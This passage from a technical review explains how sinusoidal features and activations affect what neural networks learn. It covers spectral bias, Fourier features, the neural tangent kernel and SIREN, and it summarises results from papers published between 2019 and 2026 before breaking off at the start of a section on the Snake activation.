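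These cosines do not bias the model toward periodic functions. A Gaussian kernel is nearly zero far from the data, so the exact kernel machine's prediction returns to zero there. The random features reproduce this behaviour only over a bounded region. Further out, the phases of the $D$ cosines are unrelated, and their average fluctuates around zero by typically $1/\sqrt{2D}$, or about 0.03 for 500 frequencies.

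### Spectral bias

Researchers later put sines and cosines in front of MLPs to fix a different problem, which was that ordinary networks learn rapid variation slowly. Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2019) named the problem in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*. They trained a ReLU network with six layers of 256 units on 200 evenly spaced samples of a sum of ten sines. The sines had 5, 10, 15 and so on up to 50 cycles between 0 and 1, so the fastest had four samples per cycle. During training, they measured how much of each sine was present in the network's output. The network learned the slow sines first, even when the amplitudes rose from 0.1 for the slowest to 1 for the fastest, so that most of the error lay in the fast ones.

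Their explanation starts from the kinks in a ReLU network's output. With one input, the strength of frequency $k$ in that output falls as $1/k^2$, multiplied by a factor limited by the size of the weights. All else equal, a wave with 50 cycles has one hundredth the strength of one with 5. Gradient descent enlarges the weights only gradually, so the network learns high frequencies later. Small random changes to the trained weights also destroyed high frequencies before low ones.

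Spectral bias can be useful. When Rahaman and colleagues added high-frequency noise to the labels of handwritten digits, the network learned the true labels before the noise, and its error on clean data dipped early in training. But in a photograph or a wave with many cycles, the rapid variation is part of what the network should learn.

Spectral bias concerns how fast a network learns inside the training window, so curing it does not necessarily help the network to extrapolate.

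### From positional encodings to random Fourier features

By 2020, two well-known systems used sines and cosines as inputs. The Transformer (2017) marks the position of each word in a text with sines and cosines whose wavelengths increase by a constant factor. NeRF (2020) reconstructs a three-dimensional scene from photographs with an MLP that maps a point in space to a colour and a density. NeRF replaces each of the point's coordinates with sines and cosines at doubling frequencies, and its images are blurry without them.

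To explain why such encodings help, Tancik, Srinivasan and colleagues (2020), in *Fourier Features Let Networks Learn High Frequency Functions in Low Dimensional Domains*, combined them with Rahimi and Recht's random frequencies. Their map is

$$\gamma(v)=\left[\cos(2\pi Bv),\ \sin(2\pi Bv)\right],$$

where $v$ is a point with coordinates between 0 and 1, and $B$ is a matrix with one row for each frequency. Each entry of $B$ comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$. For an image, a row such as $(3,4)$ gives a diagonal wave with 3 cycles across the width and 4 down the height. Tancik and colleagues used 256 rows, kept them fixed, and trained an ordinary ReLU network on $\gamma(v)$. Rahimi and Recht had placed only a linear model on top of their features.

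### The neural tangent kernel

Tancik and colleagues' explanation uses the neural tangent kernel, which describes how a correction at one training point changes the network's output at another. Let $f(x;\theta)$ be a network with weights $\theta$, and let the loss be $\frac12\sum_j(f(x_j)-y_j)^2$. One step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ changes the weights by

$$\Delta\theta=-\eta\sum_j\left(f(x_j)-y_j\right)\nabla_\theta f(x_j).$$

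If the step is small, the output at $x_i$ changes by about $\nabla_\theta f(x_i)\cdot\Delta\theta$. Substituting the first formula gives

$$\Delta f(x_i)\approx-\eta\sum_jK_{ij}\left(f(x_j)-y_j\right),\qquad K_{ij}=\nabla_\theta f(x_i)\cdot\nabla_\theta f(x_j).$$

The matrix $K$ is the neural tangent kernel evaluated at the training points. In general it changes as the weights change. In the limit of infinitely wide layers and infinitely small steps, it stays fixed throughout training, so the errors follow a simple rule.

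Each step turns the list of errors $e$, with entries $f(x_i)-y_i$, into $(I-\eta K)e$. Because $K$ is symmetric, $e$ is a sum of eigenvectors of $K$, which are patterns that $K$ only rescales. One step multiplies the part of the error along an eigenvector with eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ by $1-\eta\lambda_i$, and $t$ steps multiply it by about $\exp(-\eta\lambda_it)$. The parts with larger eigenvalues therefore shrink faster.

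Two training points are enough to see where spectral bias comes from. Suppose they are close together, so that correcting one moves the other almost as much:

$$K=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.98\\0.98&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

An error that both points share, $(1,1)$, has eigenvalue 1.98, and a difference between them, $(1,-1)$, has eigenvalue 0.02. With a learning rate of 0.1, gradient descent takes about 20 steps to remove 99% of the shared error, but about 2,300 for the difference. Fine detail consists of such differences between neighbours. If the off-diagonal entries were 0.5 instead, the eigenvalues would be 1.5 and 0.5, and the difference would take only about three times as long to remove as the shared error.

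Fourier features reduce the off-diagonal entries of the kernel matrix. The dot product $\gamma(v)\cdot\gamma(v')$ is the sum of $\cos(2\pi b_j\cdot(v-v'))$ over the rows $b_j$ of $B$, so it depends only on the difference between the two points. All the vectors $\gamma(v)$ have the same length, so the kernel of the network on top depends only on this dot product. The combined kernel is therefore shift-invariant, and a larger $\sigma$ makes it narrower. For evenly spaced points on a circle, the eigenvectors of the kernel matrix are sines and cosines, so the network learns each frequency in the target at its own speed.

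The theory predicted the results of a small test well. Tancik and colleagues trained networks on 32 points of a one-dimensional signal, using whole-number frequencies $j$ with amplitudes $1/j^p$. Lowering $p$ gives the high frequencies more weight. It made the training error fall faster, but the error on held-out points was lowest at $p=1$.

### Underfitting, overfitting and the choice of sigma

Random frequencies show the same trade-off. With a small $\sigma$, neighbouring points remain strongly linked and fine detail has tiny eigenvalues, so the result is too smooth. With a very large $\sigma$, the points are almost independent, so the network fits each one quickly but produces noisy values between them. When Tancik and colleagues drew 16 frequencies from each of four distributions (normal, uniform, log-uniform and Laplacian), the test error depended on the standard deviation and hardly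 at all on the distribution's shape.

For the image tests, they trained a separate network for each 512 × 512 image on a grid containing a quarter of its pixels, then measured the error on an offset grid of the same size. They used 16 photographs and 16 images of text to choose $\sigma$ for each type, and another 16 of each for testing. The best $\sigma$ was 10 for photographs and 14 for images of text, which have sharper edges. The scores below are peak signal-to-noise ratios in decibels, where an increase of 10 means a tenth of the squared error. The exception is the 3D shape score, which measures the overlap between the predicted and true shapes near the surface and has a maximum of 1.

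| Input to the network | Photographs | Text | 3D shapes | MRI | New views of a scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw coordinates | 19.32 | 18.40 | 0.864 | 26.14 | 22.41 |
| One sine and cosine per coordinate | 21.71 | 20.48 | 0.892 | 28.58 | 23.16 |
| NeRF-style encoding, tuned | 24.95 | 27.57 | 0.960 | 32.23 | 25.28 |
| Random Fourier features | 25.57 | 30.47 | 0.973 | 34.51 | 25.48 |

On text, random features reduced the squared error to about a sixteenth of that with raw coordinates. On photographs, they scored only 0.6 decibels higher than the NeRF-style encoding, a small lead given that scores varied between images with a standard deviation of about 4. The NeRF-style encoding contains only horizontal and vertical waves, and in a separate test it did worse on diagonal ones. The networks for 3D shapes were also compact, at 2 MB each, compared with 7 to 79 MB for the original shape files.

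In the image tests, the held-out pixels lay between training pixels, so the scores measure interpolation. They show that Fourier features overcome spectral bias, but not that a network can continue a pattern past the edge of the image.

Tancik and colleagues also tried learning the frequencies. They used Adam, a common variant of gradient descent, to train $B$ together with the other weights, starting from three values of $\sigma$. The frequencies barely moved from where they started, so training could not make up for a poor initial $\sigma$, and the results were no better than with fixed frequencies.

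### How sigma changes what the network learns first

Wang, Wang and Perdikaris (2020), in *On the eigenvector bias of Fourier feature networks*, worked out the effect of a frequency exactly in a very small case. For a linear model with a single frequency $b$ on the interval from 0 to 1, the kernel is $\cos(b(x-x'))$. Its eigenfunctions, the continuous version of eigenvectors, have the form $C_1\cos bx+C_2\sin bx$, and its two nonzero eigenvalues are

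$$\lambda=\frac12\left(1\pm\frac{\sin b}{b}\right).$$

The eigenfunctions have the same frequency as the input feature. A larger $\sigma$ makes a large $b$ more likely, so it leads the model to learn higher-frequency waves. When $b$ is large, the two eigenvalues are also nearly equal, so the model learns the wave about equally quickly whatever its phase.

For deeper networks, Wang and colleagues computed the eigenvectors numerically and found the same pattern. They then trained networks on $\sin(2\pi x)+\sin(20\pi x)$, a slow wave plus one ten times faster. With $\sigma=1$ the network learned the slow wave first, as an ordinary MLP would, but with $\sigma=10$ it learned the fast wave first. (They omit the factor $2\pi$ from the map, so their 10 is about 1.6 on Tancik and colleagues' scale.) A network first learns the patterns with the largest eigenvalues, and the designer can change which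 patterns those are, so spectral bias is not a fixed preference for low frequencies.

The same $\sigma=10$ made results worse on a smoother target, $\sin(\pi x)+\sin(2\pi x)$, with only 20 training points. The network matched all the points but oscillated rapidly between them.

For targets with both slow and fast parts, Wang and colleagues used several values of $\sigma$ at once. They passed the input through a separate Fourier map for each value, ran each result through the same network, and combined the outputs linearly. In one of their tests, they solved a differential equation whose solution is $\sin(2\pi x)+0.1\sin(50\pi x)$. An ordinary physics-informed network had not found the solution after at least a million iterations. A network using both $\sigma=1$ and $\sigma=10$ had an error of 0.14% after 40,000 iterations.

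### Choosing sigma in 2025 and 2026

Random Fourier features with a preset spread are still in use, for example in *PINNeval* (2026), a benchmark for physics-informed networks that draws its frequencies from a normal distribution. Recent work has mostly tried to replace trial and error in choosing the spread.

*Functional-prior-based approaches to Bayesian PDE-constrained inversion using physics-informed neural networks* (2026) proposes using Bochner's theorem to calculate $\sigma$ when we know how smooth the target should be. If the similarity between two points should fall with distance as $e^{-x^2/l^2}$, the matching spread is $\sigma=1/(\sqrt2\,\pi l)$. By this rule, $\sigma=10$, which worked best for photographs, corresponds to a length $l$ of about 2% of the image's width.

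Dadela, Kania and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Energy Centroid*, choose $\sigma$ from the image itself. They first find the best $\sigma$ for ten calibration images by search. For a new image, they compute the average frequency, weighted by the energy at each frequency, and use the $\sigma$ of the calibration image with the closest average. In tests on 90 other images, the best $\sigma$ rose with the size of the network, from two layers of 128 units to four layers of 512. An earlier method, FreSh, chooses $\sigma$ so that the untrained network's output has a similar spectrum to the image. Deeper untrained networks already produce higher frequencies, so FreSh tended to lower $\sigma$ for them when it should have raised it. Dadela and colleagues also apply their method to a similar setting in SIREN, a network with sine in every layer.

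Another option is to use many values of $\sigma$. *RANDSMAPs* (2026) draws a new one at random from a range before drawing each frequency, which produces a mixture of narrow and wide kernels. Searching for a single value also remains common. *Kolmogorov-Arnold Fourier Networks* (2025) settled on 1.64 for a set of small photographs after trying values from 0.1 to 3. *A Novel Fourier Feature Network for Solving Partial Differential Equations* (Yang, Su and colleagues, 2026) steps through a range of scales and keeps the one with the smallest error. This search takes little compute because the method, like Rahimi and Recht's, places only a linear model on top of fixed random waves, so each trial is a single least-squares calculation.

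### Harmonic frequencies repeat and random ones do not

All these methods adjust how widely the frequencies spread. Whether the output repeats depends instead on how the frequencies relate to one another.

Suppose every input frequency is a harmonic of $1/T$. Any network on top of these features then repeats exactly with period $T$, for the same reason as Dong and Ni's network with a single frequency. *Enforcing exact boundary and initial conditions in the deep mixed residual method* (2020) uses the map

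$$x\to\left\{\sin\frac{2\pi jx}{T},\ \cos\frac{2\pi jx}{T}\right\}_{j=1}^{k}.$$

The network of Aguilar and colleagues that continued a sine wave from the pair $(\sin x,\cos x)$ is the case $k=1$. With several inputs, each can have its own period. Dong and Ni also describe networks whose output repeats in one direction but not another.

Novello (2022), in *Understanding Sinusoidal Neural Networks*, tested the idea on a square wave with period 2. The network's first layer had five sine units, fixed at the first five odd harmonics, and a second layer of sine units supplied higher harmonics. Novello trained the network on a single period, excluding small intervals around the jumps, and the output repeated that period along the whole real line.

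Frequencies drawn from a normal distribution almost certainly have no common period. Rounding on a computer gives them one, but it is far too long to matter. Outside the training window, the output of a network built on these frequencies keeps oscillating, unlike that of a plain ReLU or tanh network, but it doesn't repeat the pattern.

For example, let the target be $\cos(2\pi x)$, with period 1, and suppose the two available frequencies are 0.9 and 1.1. Adding half of each wave gives

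$$\tfrac12\cos(2\pi\cdot0.9x)+\tfrac12\cos(2\pi\cdot1.1x)=\cos(2\pi x)\cos(0.2\pi x).$$

Over a training window from −0.5 to 0.5, which holds one full cycle, the second factor stays between 0.95 and 1, so the sum is never more than 0.05 from the target. Outside the window, the two waves diverge.

| $x$ | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
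| Sum of the two waves | 1 | −0.95 | 0.81 | 0.31 | −0.31 | −0.81 | −1 | 1 |

At $x=5$ the prediction is upside down. It matches the target again at $x=10$, because 0.9 and 1.1 are both multiples of 0.1 and so share a period of 10. With frequencies of 1 and 2, the shared period would have been 1, and a fit to one cycle would have held everywhere.

A more complicated network on top does not remove the problem. Novello proves that a sine network with one hidden layer can produce only frequencies that are whole-number combinations of its input frequencies, and that adding hidden units creates no others. The right frequency in this example is one of those combinations, since $5\times1.1-5\times0.9=1$. But if the hidden weights are no larger than 1, Novello's bound limits the amplitude of that combination in each hidden unit to less than one ten-millionth. Training on a short window also does little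 to favor this combination, because the simple sum already fits well.

When each frequency is double the previous one, as in NeRF, all the frequencies are harmonics of the lowest. NeRF scales its coordinates to lie between −1 and 1, and its slowest wave has period 2, so the encoding repeats beyond the edge of the scene. The output is therefore periodic, but its period is the width of the whole scene and does not depend on any pattern inside it.

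This may explain why Powell and colleagues could use doubling frequencies to continue a wave with 24 cycles across the range, but not one with 17 or about 22.6. The features with 8, 16 and 32 cycles all repeat every eighth of the range, which holds exactly three of the 24 cycles, so a network that relied on those features would continue the wave correctly. An eighth of the range does not hold a whole number of cycles of either of the other two waves.

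### When the period is wrong

The network is guaranteed to repeat exactly with whatever period the designer supplies, even if that period is wrong. For example, the main lunar tide has a period of about 12.42 hours. If a designer sets $T$ to 12 hours and trains the network on one cycle, the fit can look good, but the network predicts high tide about 25 minutes too early in the next cycle and 50 minutes too early in the one after. After a little over a week, it predicts high tide when the tide is actually low.

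More data cannot correct this. The features at times $x$ and $x+12$ are identical, so the network must give the same output at both, even if the measured water levels differ. Training on squared error pushes the output towards the average of the conflicting measurements. Over about 15 days, every stage of the tide occurs at each hour of the clock, so the average is nearly the same for every hour and the output is close to a flat line. The high training error would indicate a problem, but training cannot correct $T$ because none of the network's weights change it.

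If $T$ is too long but is a whole multiple of the true period, the network can still represent the pattern, though it needs more data. With $T$ set to a week, for example, it can learn a daily cycle, but it needs training data from all seven days because nothing forces its output on Tuesday to match its output on Monday.

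## Sine in every layer: SIREN and the control of its frequencies, 2020 to 2026

In 2020, Sitzmann, Martel and colleagues made sine the activation function of every hidden layer in *Implicit Neural Representations with Periodic Activation Functions*, whereas Fourier features apply sines only to the network's input. They called the network SIREN, for sinusoidal representation network. Gradient descent can change all of its frequencies, but their initial values depend on $\omega_0$, a number the designer chooses, much as the frequencies of random Fourier features depend on $\sigma$.

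Sitzmann and colleagues wanted to store one signal in detail. Their network takes a position and returns the signal's value there, such as the colour of a photograph at a pixel's coordinates. Training fits the weights to a single photograph, recording or shape, so each new signal needs its own set of weights. Researchers call such a network an implicit neural representation. The positions lie between −1 and 1, and the output outside that range doesn't matter because the network isn't meant to extrapolate the signal.

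### The layer and its starting weights

Each hidden layer computes

$$\sin\left(\omega_0(Wx+b)\right),$$

and the last layer is linear. Sitzmann and colleagues found that such networks trained slowly and fitted poorly unless they chose the starting weights carefully. Their method keeps the sums that enter the sine units at about the same spread in every layer, however deep the network is.

In SIREN's first layer, each weight starts as a uniform random draw from between $-1/n$ and $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of inputs, and is multiplied by $\omega_0 = 30$. With one input, the angular frequencies therefore lie between −30 and 30. Across an input window of length 2, the fastest sine completes at most $60/2\pi$, or about 9.5, cycles. Over several cycles, a sine's values cluster near 1 and −1, following the U-shaped arcsine distribution, which has mean 0 and variance ½.

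A unit in the second layer adds up $n$ of these values, where $n$ is now the width of the layer. Leave $\omega_0$ aside for a moment, and suppose that the weights are uniform between $-c/\sqrt n$ and $c/\sqrt n$. Each weight has variance $c^2/3n$, so the sum has variance

$$n\cdot\frac{c^2}{3n}\cdot\frac12=\frac{c^2}{6}.$$

With many terms, the sum is also approximately normal. Sitzmann and colleagues set $c=\sqrt6$, which makes the variance 1. The sine of such a sum again has roughly an arcsine distribution, so the third layer's inputs are distributed much like the second's, and the same argument applies to every later layer. Most of the sums fall where the sine curve is fairly straight, so frequencies rise only slowly from layer to layer.

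*Implicit Neural Representations with Periodic Activation Functions* (2020) includes $\omega_0$ in the later layers and divides the initial weights there by 30, so that the two factors cancel. The network starts as the same function but trains faster. The paper's extended version attributes the speedup to the gradients for these weights, which become 30 times larger. Adam's step size hardly depends on the size of the gradient, so under Adam the benefit comes instead from the multiplication by $\omega_0$, which makes each step change the product $\omega_0W$ about 30 times as much.

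The argument is approximate. Morsali, Vaez and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Sinusoidal Activation Families for Implicit Neural Representations*, point out that the output of a first-layer unit $\sin(ax+b)$ has the same distribution for every phase $b$ only if $a$ is a multiple of $\pi$. For other values of $a$, its mean over the window is $\sin(a)\sin(b)/a$, which is generally not 0. The mean can be as large as 0.45 at $a=2$ but is at most 0.03 at $a=30$, so the approximation is good for most units when $\omega_0$ is 30.

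### What SIREN could represent

SIREN fitted a single image in a few hundred training steps, which took a few seconds. On a video of 300 frames at 512 × 512 pixels, its peak signal-to-noise ratio averaged 29.90 decibels, compared with 25.12 for a ReLU network, so its squared error was about a third as large. A 260 kB SIREN reproduced a detailed statue whose plain mesh takes up 293 MB, and a SIREN of about 1 MB reproduced a room whose mesh takes up 579 MB.

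A ReLU network with a NeRF-style encoding also fitted the test image well. SIREN had a clearer advantage on derivatives. A ReLU network is made of linear pieces, so its second derivative is zero wherever it exists. The derivative of a sine is a cosine, which is a shifted sine, so the derivatives of a SIREN are as smooth and detailed as the network itself. Sitzmann and colleagues could therefore reconstruct photographs by training on their gradients alone. In a test on the Helmholtz equation, which describes waves of a single frequency, SIREN matched a conventional solver, while networks with ReLU, tanh and radial basis functions failed.

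They also tested whether SIRENs could fill in missing pixels in 32 × 32 images of faces. A second network took the known pixels as input and produced the weights of a SIREN. With 10 known pixels, the mean squared error was 0.033, against 0.039 for an earlier method. With 1,000, it was 0.008 against 0.009. The information used to fill in the missing pixels came from other faces in the training data, not from any repetition in the image.

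All of these tests are inside the window. Outside it, a SIREN keeps oscillating, but its randomly drawn first-layer frequencies, like those of random Fourier features, have no useful common period.

### How depth creates frequencies

The first layer of a SIREN is a set of Fourier features with adjustable frequencies. The second layer takes the sine of a sum of sines, which produces frequencies that the first layer does not contain. With one wave of angular frequency $\omega$ and weight $a$, the result is a sum of odd harmonics:

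$$\sin(a\sin\omega x)=2J_1(a)\sin\omega x+2J_3(a)\sin3\omega x+2J_5(a)\sin5\omega x+\dots$$

The numbers $J_k(a)$ are values of the Bessel functions, which resemble slowly fading waves. The table gives the weight of each harmonic.

| $a$ | $\omega$ | $3\omega$ | $5\omega$ | $7\omega$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.04 | 0.0005 | 0.000003 |
| 2 | 1.15 | 0.26 | 0.01 | 0.0003 |
| 3 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.09 | 0.005 |

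When $a$ is 1, the outer sine receives values between −1 and 1, where it is almost a straight line, so the wave passes through nearly unchanged. When $a$ is 3, the inner wave rises past $\pi/2$, where the outer sine peaks, to 3, where the outer sine has fallen to 0.14. Each crest therefore splits into two, and the third harmonic is nearly as strong as the fundamental. Adding a bias inside the outer sine also produces even harmonics.

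Novello, Aldana and colleagues (2024), in *Tuning the Frequencies*, give the general formula, which extends Novello's earlier result to inputs with several coordinates. A second-layer unit that combines $m$ waves expands as

$$\sin\Big(\sum_{j=1}^m a_j\sin(\omega_jx+\varphi_j)+b\Big)=\sum_{k}\alpha_k\sin\Big(\sum_jk_j(\omega_jx+\varphi_j)+b\Big),\qquad \alpha_k=\prod_jJ_{k_j}(a_j).$$

The sum on the right runs over every list of integers $k=(k_1,\dots,k_m)$. The first layer determines which frequencies are possible, and the weights $a_j$ determine how strong each one is. With first-layer frequencies of 1 and 20, the unit can also produce frequencies such as 19, 21, 39 and 41.

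The number of possible frequencies grows quickly with the number of waves. If each $k_j$ can be any integer from −2 to 2, ten waves yield up to 4,882,812 nonzero frequencies. The unit has only 31 adjustable numbers (ten frequencies, ten phases, ten weights and a bias), so training cannot set the amplitudes of all these frequencies independently. Because so few numbers control so many frequencies, a small SIREN can hold a detailed image, but changing one weight can add unwanted detail elsewhere.

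The amplitudes have a simple upper limit:

$$|\alpha_k|\le\prod_j\frac{(|a_j|/2)^{|k_j|}}{|k_j|!}.$$

If both weights in the example are 1, the limit is 0.25 for the term with frequency 21 and 0.0625 for the term with frequency 41. The actual values are 0.19 and 0.05. Small hidden weights therefore suppress the more complicated combinations without removing them.

### Choosing omega-zero

Sitzmann and colleagues used $\omega_0=30$ because it worked well in their tests. De Avila Belbute-Peres and Kolter (2022), in *Simple Initialization and Parametrization of Sinusoidal Networks via Their Kernel Bandwidth*, looked for a way to calculate a suitable value. They simplified the network by applying $\omega_0$, which they write as $\omega$, only in the first layer and drawing the weights from a normal distribution with variance $2/n$. They then derived the network's neural tangent kernel. With one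 hidden layer, the part of the kernel that depends on the distance $d$ between two points is approximately $e^{-\omega^2d^2/2}$. A larger $\omega$ therefore narrows the kernel and lets the network learn finer detail, as a larger $\sigma$ does with Fourier features.

They tested this on a 512 × 512 image made of two waves, with 128 cycles across and 32 cycles down. The final errors fell into three groups, depending on whether the network had learned neither wave, only the slow one, or both. The network began to learn the slow wave efficiently at about $\omega=4$ and the fast one at about $\omega=16$. They therefore suggest setting $\omega$ to about an eighth of the highest frequency in the signal.

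The kernel explains only part of this result. At $\omega=16$, the first layer starts with waves of typically about 5 cycles across the image, far fewer than 128, so composition and training have to supply the higher frequencies. De Avila Belbute-Peres and Kolter saw some networks with a small $\omega$ move from one error level to a lower one partway through training, as their first-layer weights grew. Starting with too small an $\omega$ therefore slows training but does not always prevent success. Too large an $\omega$ causes overfitting, just as too large a $\sigma$ does.

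Their simplified network matched or beat their reproduction of SIREN on most tasks. On the video of a cat, it scored 34.03 decibels and the reproduced SIREN scored 32.09. But Sitzmann and colleagues had reported 29.90 for SIREN on that video. The two SIREN scores differ by 2.19 decibels, more than the 1.94 between the simplified network and the reproduced SIREN, so small leads in this literature are weak evidence that one design is better.

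Sound makes the choice harder because a recording contains many cycles. A five-second note at 440 hertz has 2,200 cycles, whereas the fastest first-layer unit starts with 9.5. In *Improving Accuracy and Efficiency of Implicit Neural Representations* (2025), a standard SIREN became less accurate as the frequencies in the audio rose, and its output fell almost to zero for the highest ones. The same network remained accurate on all the signals when it was initialised with a different method, called WINNER.

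Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Representing Sounds as Neural Amplitude Fields*, tested 48 designs on speech and music, combining three ways of encoding time with 16 activation functions. Sine clearly outperformed most of the other activations, and adding Fourier features at the input improved it further. But the designer of a sine network still had to tune the encoding carefully and match the starting scale to the frequencies of the recording. Li and colleagues consider this sensitivity a serious weakness and propose a different architecture, with learned sines and cosines on its connections, to avoid it.

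### Freezing the first layer

Novello and colleagues use their expansion to control the frequencies more directly. Their method, TUNER, fixes the first-layer frequencies at whole-number multiples of $2\pi/p$, so the entire network repeats exactly with period $p$. Training adjusts only the phases and the strengths of the combinations.

They choose $p$ to make one period cover the whole image, so the network repeats the image and not the patterns inside it.

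The chosen multiples must also be able to produce every frequency in the image. In one test, Novello and colleagues used only pairs of odd numbers, such as 3 cycles across and 5 down, and the reconstruction was poor. Moving half a period both across and down shifts such a wave by $\frac12(3+5)=4$ cycles. The shift is always a whole number of cycles because the sum of two odd numbers is even, so every input wave, and therefore the output, repeats after this move. Adding one wave with a single cycle across and another with a single cycle down removed this false repetition.

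To limit high frequencies, they cap the hidden weights, which reduces the amplitudes of complicated combinations through the bound above. They also limit first-layer frequencies to about a third of the highest frequency they want to allow, and place 70% of the layer's waves at low frequencies. With a limit of 128, first-layer frequencies up to 43 worked well, while frequencies up to 128 gave a noisy result. The cap on the weights reduces high frequencies gradually, whereas an earlier method, BACON, cuts off the spectrum abruptly, which can leave ripples around sharp edges.

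### Spurious frequencies in deep networks

Adding layers to a standard SIREN can make its output noisier. In *A new initialisation to Control Gradients in Sinusoidal Neural network*, Combette, Venaille and Pustelnik (2025) traced this to the approximations in the original initialisation. Their analysis assumes very wide layers, in which the sums entering the sine units are normally distributed.

Let $q$ be the variance of those sums in one layer, and ignore the biases, which are tiny in a wide SIREN. The sine of a normal variable has mean square $(1-e^{-2q})/2$, so the variance in the next layer is

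$$q'=\frac{c^2}{3}\cdot\frac{1-e^{-2q}}{2}.$$

With $c=\sqrt6$, this settles at about 0.80 and not at the intended value of 1. The discrepancy does little harm in itself, but it comes with a problem in the slopes. The derivative of sine is cosine, so each layer multiplies the mean squared slope of the output by

$$g=\frac{c^2}{3}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-2q}}{2},$$

which is about 1.2 for the original SIREN. Over ten layers, typical slopes grow about 2.5-fold. A function whose values stay between the same limits can only become steeper by oscillating faster, so an untrained deep network already contains frequencies that its first layer does not.

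Combette and colleagues propose $c=\sqrt3$ with zero biases. The variance $q$ then shrinks slowly towards 0 with depth, and $g$ approaches 1, so the slopes neither grow nor vanish. Small sums also keep the sine units in the nearly straight part of the curve, where they create few new frequencies, so the first layer largely sets the initial frequency range. A second solution keeps $q$ at exactly 1 and also stabilises the slopes, but deep networks using it were slightly noisier.

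In one test, they trained networks with ten hidden layers on a 128 × 128 image and evaluated them on a 512 × 512 grid. The original SIREN and several later designs produced noise between the training pixels, while the new initialisation preserved sharp features without this noise. They regard TUNER as an empirical method that needs considerable adjustment for each problem. Their formula still leaves the designer to choose $\omega_0$, and it describes the network before training, but the weights can grow during training.

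### Learning the activation function itself

Morsali and colleagues give the network more freedom instead of less. Their activation function, STAF, is a sum of $\tau$ sines,

$$\rho(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{\tau}C_i\sin(\Omega_ix+\Phi_i),$$

and training adjusts its amplitudes, frequencies and phases along with the ordinary weights. All units in a layer share one such function, so 25 terms in each of three layers add only 225 parameters. SIREN is the special case with a single fixed sine.

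Morsali and colleagues prove that a network with the STAF activation is equivalent to a larger sine network with a particular structure in its weights. The number of potential frequencies grows by a factor of $\tau^K$, where $\tau$ is the number of sines in the activation and $K$ limits how many input frequencies a combination can add together. With five sines and combinations of up to three, the factor is 125. STAF often reconstructed images, sound and shapes more accurately than SIREN and other recent designs. Still, the researchers conclude that periodic activations reduce spectral bias without eliminating it, and they recommend keeping $\tau$ small unless the improvement justifies the extra computation. Nothing in the method ties the learned frequencies to a common period, so the extra freedom helps the network fit detail inside the training window but doesn't ensure that a pattern will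 repeat correctly outside it.

### Frequencies that rise during training

In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward, two groups found that sine units speed up learning but disagreed about why. In 2021 Li and Pathak argued that the units learn low frequencies, which smooth out noise in the training targets. In 2022 Ge Yang and colleagues argued that the units learn high frequencies, which capture fine detail.

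*Frequency and Generalization of Periodic Activation Functions in Reinforcement Learning* (Mavor-Parker, Sargent and colleagues, 2024) compares both designs on simulated robots. Each design has sine units only in the first layer of the critic, the network that estimates future reward, followed by ReLU layers. A separate network, identical in all the comparisons, chooses the robot's actions.

The first-layer frequencies rose to similar values in both designs, almost regardless of where they started. Only runs with very high starting frequencies differed, and the robots in those runs performed badly. Mavor-Parker and colleagues attribute most of the rise to the general growth of weights common in reinforcement learning. A sine unit's weights are its frequencies, so the unit oscillates faster as they grow, whether or not this helps with the task. In Tancik and colleagues' experiment, by contrast,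 learned frequencies barely moved. Gradient descent can leave frequencies near their starting values or move them far away, and neither outcome shows that it has found the target's frequencies.

High frequencies made the agents more sensitive to noise. When Mavor-Parker and colleagues added moderate noise to the observations after training, a four-legged robot trained to run earned a reward of about 250 with the sine critic and about 400 with a ReLU critic. With little noise, the sine version had done better. The critic doesn't choose actions after training, so its sensitivity must have affected the action network during training. Measurements across eight tasks support this explanation. The noise changed the first layer's output by an average squared distance of 209 in the sine critics and 40 in the ReLU critics.

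Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, limits the rise in frequencies. With a coefficient of 0.1, the sine critics became about as robust as ReLU critics without weight decay on six of the eight tasks, and on the other two they earned more reward early in training. But ReLU critics with the same penalty did at least as well as the sine critics on every task, so sine units still had no advantage under noise.

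### When the target does not oscillate

Wei, Zampetakis and Sous (2026), in *Extrapolation across Phase Transitions with Polynomial and Kernel Regression*, tested how well SIREN extrapolates on targets that do not repeat. They trained models on one phase of a physical system and tested them on another. The first target was the free energy of a simple magnet as a function of temperature and magnetisation, which has one minimum above a critical temperature of 1.5 and two below it. The models were trained on temperatures from 2 to 3 and tested on 1 to 2. The second target was the measured intensity of electrons leaving a superconducting material, with training data from 95 to 150 kelvin and test data from 65 to 95.

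The errors below are mean squared errors divided by the variance of the true values in the test region. A model that always predicted the average of those values would score 1.

| Model | Magnet | Superconductor |
|---|---|---|
| SIREN | 5.3 | 1.1 |
| MLP with Fourier features | 4.2 | 0.094 |
| Ordinary MLP | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Linear model on random Fourier features | 0.028 | 0.034 |
| Polynomial | 0.048 | 0.038 |

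On the magnet, SIREN's error was about 26 times that of the ordinary MLP, and its predicted surface oscillated strongly where the true one has two smooth valleys. The ordinary MLP also missed the second valley, but its smooth continuation happened to stay closer to the true surface. SIREN oscillated even though its $\omega_0$ values were the lowest that Wei and colleagues tried, 2 for the first layer and 1 for the others. They chose the settings by the error on held-out points in the training region, which did not reveal the oscillation outside it.

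The linear model on random Fourier features had the lowest error of the five on both targets, so sines as such were not the cause either. Its frequencies were fixed, and for the magnet they were so low that a typical wave along the temperature axis was more than six times as long as the training window. Such waves complete only a fraction of a cycle between the training data and the far end of the test region, so they act more like gentle curves than repeating patterns.

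## Snake: a rising activation with a periodic part, 2020 to 2026

A designer cannot fix the harmonics in advance without knowing the period, or whether the data repeat at all. Ziyin and colleagues wanted an activation function for this situation that would work for both periodic and nonperiodic data. They accepted that sine has the right bias but objected that it is hard to optimise. Gradient descent uses only the slope at the current weights, which does not reveal the repetition further along. Adding $2\pi$ to a unit's input also leaves its output unchanged, which in their account creates infinitely many local minima. They attributed the difficulty to sine not being monotonic, since it falls as well as rises.

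### A wave on a slope

Their alternative was Snake, whose full form has a parameter $a$ that sets the frequency of the periodic part:

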